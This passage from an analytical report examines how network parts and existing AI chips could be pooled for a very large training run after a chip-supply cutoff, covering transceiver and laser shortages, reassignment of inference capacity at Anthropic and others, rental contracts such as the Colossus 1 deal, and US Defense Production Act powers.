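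Transceiver assembly depends much less on Taiwan. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies supply about two-thirds of the world's data center transceivers. Innolight alone has 27 percent of revenue, and Coherent, an American company, has 17 percent. Innolight and Eoptolink have built large factories in Thailand, where they often do the final assembly and testing for American customers.

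But these transceiver factories depend on Broadcom and Marvell for signal processors. If TSMC makes those chips, as seems likely for the fastest models, a cutoff would disrupt transceiver production as soon as the factories' stocks ran out. Manufacturers are developing transceivers without these processors, known as linear pluggable optics. These also use less power, though older switches may not produce a clean enough signal for them.

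Lasers come from a separate supply chain. Silicon doesn't emit light efficiently, so manufacturers make the lasers from indium phosphide in specialized factories, such as Lumentum's plants in Japan and Britain. The supply chain's weak points are farther upstream, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*. Sumitomo Electric and the American company AXT make almost 80 percent of indium phosphide wafers. AXT makes most of its wafers in China, which requires export licenses for them and also refines about 70 percent of the world's indium.

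A break in trade with China would therefore hurt the supply of transceivers more than a stoppage at TSMC would. Counterpoint Research doubts that Western manufacturers could replace the Chinese supply within 12 to 24 months. US regulators are considering a much narrower ban. The reported draft covers only new models of Chinese transceivers, and officials have discussed limiting it to speeds of 3.2 terabits per second, far above what most existing clusters use.

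### Shortages and prices in 2026

Lasers were the scarcest network part in 2026. TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) forecast that shipments of transceivers at 800 gigabits and above would rise from 24 million in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026. Nvidia had reserved so much laser capacity that delivery dates for other buyers stretched beyond 2027.

Lumentum's supply shortage then worsened. In July, its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said its indium phosphide factories were shipping over 30 percent less than customers wanted, compared with 25 to 30 percent less a quarter earlier. In October he said the company was sold out through early 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*. He expected a 30 percent shortfall in some products through 2028 and said new factories take three to five years. A Chinese-language account of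 the same interview, 世界新聞網's *AI光通訊缺貨看不到盡頭 Lumentum產能訂滿至2029年初*, adds that Lumentum would be unable to meet about 70 percent of demand for certain other products until the end of 2027.

Other evidence suggests the shortage could ease. In April, the market research firm LightCounting estimated that transceiver demand was about 30 percent above supply but expected the gap to close gradually by the end of the year (莊, *光通訊成AI新瓶頸！*). Coherent doubled its indium phosphide capacity a quarter early and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027. TrendForce's *AI Data Center Expansion to Drive Combined Monthly Capacity* (2026) reported that the industry's capacity for the two main types of laser was doubling to about 50.7 million a month.

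Hurlston also has a reason to stress the shortage, since it supports his company's share price. But his October statements are more recent than LightCounting's forecast, and the fact that his company is sold out for two years suggests that the shortage was not about to end.

These shortages would probably matter much less after a cutoff, because new clusters create most of the demand. A new accelerator in a three-layer network needs up to six transceivers. An existing one that joins a larger cluster needs two more at full bandwidth, or an average of 0.2 at a tenth of full bandwidth. The 131,000 transceivers in the example are less than one day's shipments at the 2026 rate. If each had eight lasers, they would contain about a million, which is also less than one day's production capacity.

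The same is true of larger pools. Each additional layer of 64-port switches at full bandwidth takes two transceivers per accelerator and one switch for every 32 accelerators. For a million accelerators, each layer would need two million transceivers, about 3 percent of the year's shipments, and 31,250 switches. At a tenth of full bandwidth, it would need 200,000 transceivers and about 3,100 switches. Links between distant sites use even fewer parts: the two-site example earlier needed 320 transceivers.

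Cost is unlikely to stop a pool either. Wang and colleagues assume $40,000 for a switch with 64 ports of 1.6 terabits and $1,200 for each transceiver. At those prices, the full-bandwidth connection costs about $240 million, or $3,650 per accelerator, roughly an eighth of what an H100 sold for. Slower parts are much cheaper. Wang and colleagues assume $450 for an 800-gigabit transceiver, which is close to the average price implied by market data. I-Connect007's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* reports TrendForce's estimate of the market's value. Dividing that $26 billion by the forecast of 63 million fast transceivers gives about $410 each, if the value and unit forecasts cover the same products. Prices after a cutoff could be very different, especially for switches that nobody could replace.

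### Where else the parts could come from

Equipment stocked for cancelled projects is the most promising source of switches and transceivers. If new accelerators stopped arriving, owners would have network equipment for halls they could no longer fill. At the 2026 rate, one month's shipments are about 5.2 million transceivers, enough to add a full-bandwidth layer for 2.6 million accelerators.

Some of that stock would go to chips that owners had received but not yet installed. A backlog of four to eight million H100e, like the one at the end of 2025, would be 1.6 to 3.2 million Blackwells. At six transceivers each, they could use two to four months of shipments. Access would also be uneven because Nvidia, Google and Meta have reserved laser production. A government or smaller developer might have to get its parts from them.

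**Reused parts** could cover a modest need for switches. Dismantling a cluster of 2,048 accelerators yields 96 switches. A developer would have to dismantle about 21 such clusters, with 44,000 accelerators in total, to join the 32 clusters at full bandwidth, but only three to join them at a tenth of full bandwidth.

Crews might not have to idle any chips, because they could remove only the spine switches from clusters that serve customers, leaving groups of 32 accelerators that still work together. Eight such clusters would supply enough switches for the one-tenth case and more than enough transceivers. But customers' requests would have to arrive over a separate network, and a group of 32 H100s wouldn't have enough memory for a 2-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits.

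Used transceivers are best placed between layers of switches. Araujo and colleagues found that failures there had almost no effect on training, because the network cards quickly rerouted the data. Failures next to the accelerators slowed training more. When a single transceiver connected to network cards cut out repeatedly for a minute, a job on 50,000 GPUs lost about a quarter of its speed during that time. Training would be more vulnerable to failures in both places with older network cards that can't reroute data as quickly.

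Replacing the fiber links between accelerators and leaf switches with **copper cables** could free as many as 131,000 transceivers, the number the core layer needs. A rack of four H100 servers holds 32 accelerators, as many as one leaf switch serves in the example, so crews could put a leaf switch in every rack and connect it to the accelerators with copper. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) describes networks that use copper for the lower links and fiber for the upper ones. This would take considerable work, though, and would not add any switches.

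**Older, slower links** are another option. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) models the training of the largest Llama 3 model on networks of two generations, one half as fast as the other. The slower network made no difference up to 2,048 GPUs, but at 4,096 it made training take 1.64 times as long. This is because the batch size is held fixed, so each GPU has less work between exchanges as the cluster grows. The result is a reason not to slow down a whole network, but a developer that used old parts only between clusters and raised the batch size would lose much less time.

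**Optical circuit switches** redirect light with devices such as tiny mirrors. The data never passes through a switch chip, so new ones might remain available after a stoppage at TSMC. Each port can connect to only one other port at a time, but training exchanges data in a predictable pattern, so software can change the connections between exchanges. Ding, Kataria and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Opus* that such a network would cost up to 4.27 times less than one with ordinary switches and lengthen each update by less than 6.7 percent. They tested the idea on up to 64 GPUs and simulated it on 2,048.

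Smaller optical switches can be cheap. *ACOS* (2026) designs a 16-GPU cluster around switches that choose between two paths, at $125.50 per GPU. Both designs replace the switches inside a cluster, which is harder than joining working clusters. A pool could use optical circuit switches only at the top layer, for gradient exchanges between fixed neighbors, and rearrange the connections when a cluster joins, leaves or fails.

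## Company accounts and contracts on freeing chips from inference

Nearly all the chips a developer might pool are already in use. In November 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had to limit the use of its products and hold back new features because it was short of computing power. CNAS collected similar statements from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and found that the most common obstacle to expansion was electricity in 2024 and 2025 and chip production in 2026. Renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, although old chips normally get cheaper. A cutoff would make this shortage worse, so every chip added to a training run would have to come from a use that someone was paying for or wanted badly.

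### What the chips do now

The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* works out the split for the first half of 2026:

| Use | Cost of computing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | at most 27% |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.64 billion | at most 7% |
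| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | at least 66% |

If Anthropic had closed Claude to everyone outside the company, it would have had at most 1.5 times as much computing for training and research. A year earlier, the same step would have nearly doubled it, because customers were using up to 44 percent of the company's computing.

OpenAI's filing is still confidential. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, and a minority to final training runs. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which Epoch AI thinks may add about 25 percent to OpenAI's total. OpenAI doesn't control the chips Microsoft uses for this, so it couldn't reassign them itself.

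Half of Google's machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, including chips that run Gemini for business customers and TPUs that Anthropic rents. If Google took back Anthropic's TPUs, it would have a larger pool, but Anthropic, another leading developer, would have a smaller one.

Meta's recommendation systems used half of its chips in mid-2025. Their share has probably fallen since, because Meta began to prioritize frontier AI late that year. But recommendations are still valuable to Meta, which credits them with much of a 5 percent rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30 percent rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Epoch AI thinks several years of similar improvements could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

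### Inference that belongs to training

Some inference doesn't serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they use their chips, with separate categories for external and internal inference. Internal inference includes tests of new models, coding agents used by the company's own staff, and rollouts for reinforcement learning. A developer that moved chips from rollouts to pretraining would weaken reinforcement learning, which is also part of training.

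Stopping the internal agents would also halt the research and engineering they do. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic had about 30,000 of them doing this work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Stopping safety research would free very little computing, since it used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July, or roughly 4 percent of all its computing.

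Anthropic hasn't said what share of its chips its largest training run uses. The table uses the division in the accounts above to show how much that run could grow if it started with 20 or 40 percent of the chips.

| Largest run's share at the start | Add half of the customers' chips | Add half of the other research and internal chips | Add both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9× | 2.2× | 3.0× |
| 40% | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.8× |

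If the run starts small, canceling experiments frees more chips than cutting off customers does, and it doesn't reduce revenue right away. But it slows progress in methods, which matters more after a supply cutoff because better methods are one of the few remaining ways to improve.

### How Colossus 1 changed hands

Colossus 1 in Memphis is the best example of a company reassigning a whole site without moving its chips. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built it for its Grok models. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over the site's entire capacity, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, "within the month," according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Epoch AI estimates the site's computing capacity at about 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

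Elon Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier. But Anthropic badly needed chips, because it had planned for tenfold annual growth and its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. It passed the new capacity on to customers at once, doubling the limits on its coding tool for paying users, removing peak-hour caps for some subscribers and letting developers send many more requests, according to the trade publication Capacity.

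The deal gave Anthropic the use of chips that another company had used to train Grok, which relieved a shortage of chips for serving customers. Anthropic manages all its chips as one shared resource, so the deal may also have freed other chips for training.

SpaceX later disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity came online. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compare the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* and note that by June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The handover seems to have taken one to two months, compared with an estimated three months to truck 100,000 H100s to another site.

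There are two accounts of why SpaceX gave up the site. In its filing, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*, SpaceX says it had enough capacity for both its own models and Anthropic. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away and run into delays on the network. The site's aging network and mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s added to the problem.

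If Bloomberg is right, SpaceX, one of the best-equipped developers, had so much trouble pooling its own sites that it rented one out. Distance alone can't explain the trouble. Light travels 10 miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and Nvidia's training test between Chicago and Virginia worked well with a round trip of 21 milliseconds. The network equipment and the mixed chips are more likely causes. SpaceX may also have had chips to spare, since it was filling Colossus 2 with newer chips of a single generation.

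Anthropic's success in serving customers with these chips doesn't show that the chips would have worked in a larger training run. Customers' requests are separate jobs, so an H100 can answer one while a GB200 answers another, and neither has to wait for the other. The rental is good evidence that an owner can hand over a site's chips in weeks, but weaker evidence that the new user can combine them into one large cluster.

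It may also take longer to get the chips back. As of June, the contract let either company give 90 days' notice to cancel after the first three months. Anthropic's October filing describes a larger deal, worth up to $120.5 billion and made up of two agreements. Neither side can give notice to cancel the first agreement before January 2027 or the second before March 2027. Even if a cutoff began in December 2026, SpaceX couldn't reclaim the chips under the first agreement until about April 2027, or those under the second until the end of May, unless Anthropic agreed.

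### Limits on customers, and the use of quiet hours

Companies can free some chips without closing a product. In March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, according to CNAS. Weekly allowances stayed the same, so the change mainly pushed people toward quieter hours.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by saying it would double its limits. Any company that cuts service alone risks losing customers to its rivals. After a cutoff, those rivals would be short of chips too, so customers might have nowhere better to go, but a rival that chose to train less could still win them over.

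Anthropic has accepted this risk to some extent. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said there is "a level of compute for model development that we will not go below," even if that makes it harder to serve customers, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

Chips that serve customers are less busy at night, so a developer could also borrow them for training. The restricted hours made up 30 of the 168 hours in a week. Suppose that a third of the chips serving paying and free users are idle the rest of the time. At Anthropic, that would come to at most:

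34% × ⅓ × 82% ≈ 9% of all its computing

The one-third figure is a guess, and the company has probably already used much of this spare time. A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. Borrowed chips are best suited to generating rollouts, which they can stop at short notice, or to training with a method like Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets groups of chips join and leave a run.

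Chips freed from inference may also be the wrong type for a training cluster. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs, and both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. According to the company's filing, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, its software for sending work to all of them "took years and significant investment to build." The article also cites analyst Patrick Moorhead's view that switching between chip types is harder for training than for running models.

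### What the chips would otherwise earn

A 100-day run on a million H100s uses:

1,000,000 × 100 × 24 = 2.4 billion chip-hours

Anthropic's recent deal with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs, or about $5.27 per GPU per hour, but many of those GPUs are faster than an H100. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* says the expansion includes GB200s. If the roughly 105,000 GPUs outside Colossus 1 are all GB200s, the 325,000 GPUs equal about 550,000 H100s. The price per H100e is then about $3.10 an hour, and the 100-day run costs about $7.5 billion.

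That may be high, because Epoch AI suspects Anthropic is paying a premium. A market index cited by CNAS put a B200 at $5.04 an hour in March 2026, or about $2 per H100e. At that price, the run would cost $4.8 billion. Both figures are based on current rents, which would probably rise sharply after a cutoff.

A company that moves chips it already has from inference to training loses the revenue they would have earned, which can be much more than the cost of renting them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $6.80 for every dollar it spent on computing for customers. If that ratio held for a million H100s at $3.10 an hour, using them for training would cost about $51 billion in revenue. This estimate is probably far too high for the first chips a company reassigns, since it would drop its least profitable work first. The company would also save partner fees and other selling costs.

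Anthropic's total revenue gives a more realistic limit for one company. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was 1.72 times that amount, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Shutting Claude down for 100 days would cost Anthropic about $18 billion in sales, and some customers wouldn't return. In exchange, Anthropic would get at most 1.5 times as much computing for training and research, if the division of its chips hadn't changed since the first half of the year.

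A developer could keep most of its income while cutting off its smaller customers. Sacra reports that about 11,900 large customers brought in 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and about 40 million smaller ones brought in the rest. Nobody outside the company knows how many chips each group uses.

### Contracts

Most leading developers rent at least some of their chips, so a pool would often need the consent of both an owner and a user. These are some of Anthropic's larger agreements, as Tom's Hardware describes them:

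| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | If Microsoft commits a serious breach or doesn't deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

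SpaceX can also leave on the same notice. For the other three suppliers, these terms cover only Anthropic's right to leave, but a supplier that took its chips back early would presumably be breaking its contract. Keeping the chips and switching them from serving to training would be simpler for Anthropic. It already moves chips between the two, and it owes Google and Amazon a minimum payment however much it uses.

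The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* puts Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045. Much of that is for chips not yet installed, so the total greatly overstates how much existing hardware is under contract. For example, a contract with the cloud company Nscale is for Nvidia's next generation of chips, and Anthropic pays only as they arrive, so after a cutoff it might never have to pay for them.

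Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A developer that turned customers away for a large training run would therefore lose income but still have to pay most of its bills.

### Would customers or training come first?

Current prices suggest that many of the chips would keep serving paying customers. These customers bring in several times what it costs to serve them, and a shortage would let developers charge more. Colossus 1 went from training to easing limits on customers because Anthropic was willing to pay for it. In the third quarter, Anthropic also bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing instead of limiting itself to what it had, and this reduced its revenue per dollar of computing. A company that depends on lenders and shareholders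 would struggle to justify giving up income for a model that might disappoint.

Yet the same accounts show that Anthropic puts most of its computing into future models even while it turns customers away. It could have served more people in early 2026 by doing less research, but it chose not to. Competition explains much of this, since customers quickly move to whichever model is best. A cutoff wouldn't end that competition, but it would stop rivals from getting ahead by buying more chips. That would make one very large training run more attractive to any company that could assemble enough chips for it.

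Training a new model can also reduce the number of chips needed to serve customers later. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. A new model that needed 40 percent less computing per task could serve the same customers with 60 percent of the chips.

Without government pressure, companies would probably keep their best customers, restrict free and cheap services, and take most of the extra chips from experiments. By the rough figures in the table above, that could make the largest run two to three times as large if it now uses a fifth of the company's chips, but less than twice as large if it uses two-fifths.

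In a war, a government that thought a better model would decide the outcome might pay for a training run that no company would choose. Using a million H100s for 100 days would cost $7.5 billion, about 3 percent of what a year of Apollo-scale spending would cost today. But the armed forces, intelligence agencies and the companies that support them would also want chips to run existing models, so inference might be a higher priority than it is now.

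### What a government could order

The main American law for directing companies in an emergency is the Defense Production Act of 1950, most of which Congress must renew every few years. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to put national defense orders ahead of other work. A president might use it to make a cloud company run a national training job before serving its other customers. The company could still charge its regular prices, and the act protects it from damages if complying forces it to break other contracts.

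A federal appeals court read that protection broadly in 1976. Eastern Air Lines had sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late, and the manufacturer blamed the priority it had given military production during the Vietnam War. The court held that the act could excuse such delays even when officials had asked informally instead of issuing formal orders.

Seizing chips would be harder to justify. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to take over steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act did include a power to requisition property at the time, but Truman hadn't followed its procedure, and that part of the act expired in 1953. The act still lets a president control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, but only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and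 that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. AI chips could well meet that test after a cutoff.

The government would also have to pay for property it took. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled on a warehouse that General Motors held on a long lease and the Army had taken over for a year. The Court held that compensation should reflect the market rent for such a short stay, including the tenant's cost of moving out. By that reasoning, a developer that lost the use of rented chips could claim their market rent, which might be far above $3.10 an hour by then.

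None of these cases involved data centers. A priority order could make one cloud company run a particular job first. But making several rivals join their clusters into one would also require them to share network designs, training software and engineers, which is hard to force on unwilling companies. Recent presidents have mostly used the act in ways that placed little burden on large companies, but none of them faced a war that cut off the supply of chips. If a company resisted, the lawsuit could last longer than the month or two it took to hand over Colossus 1.
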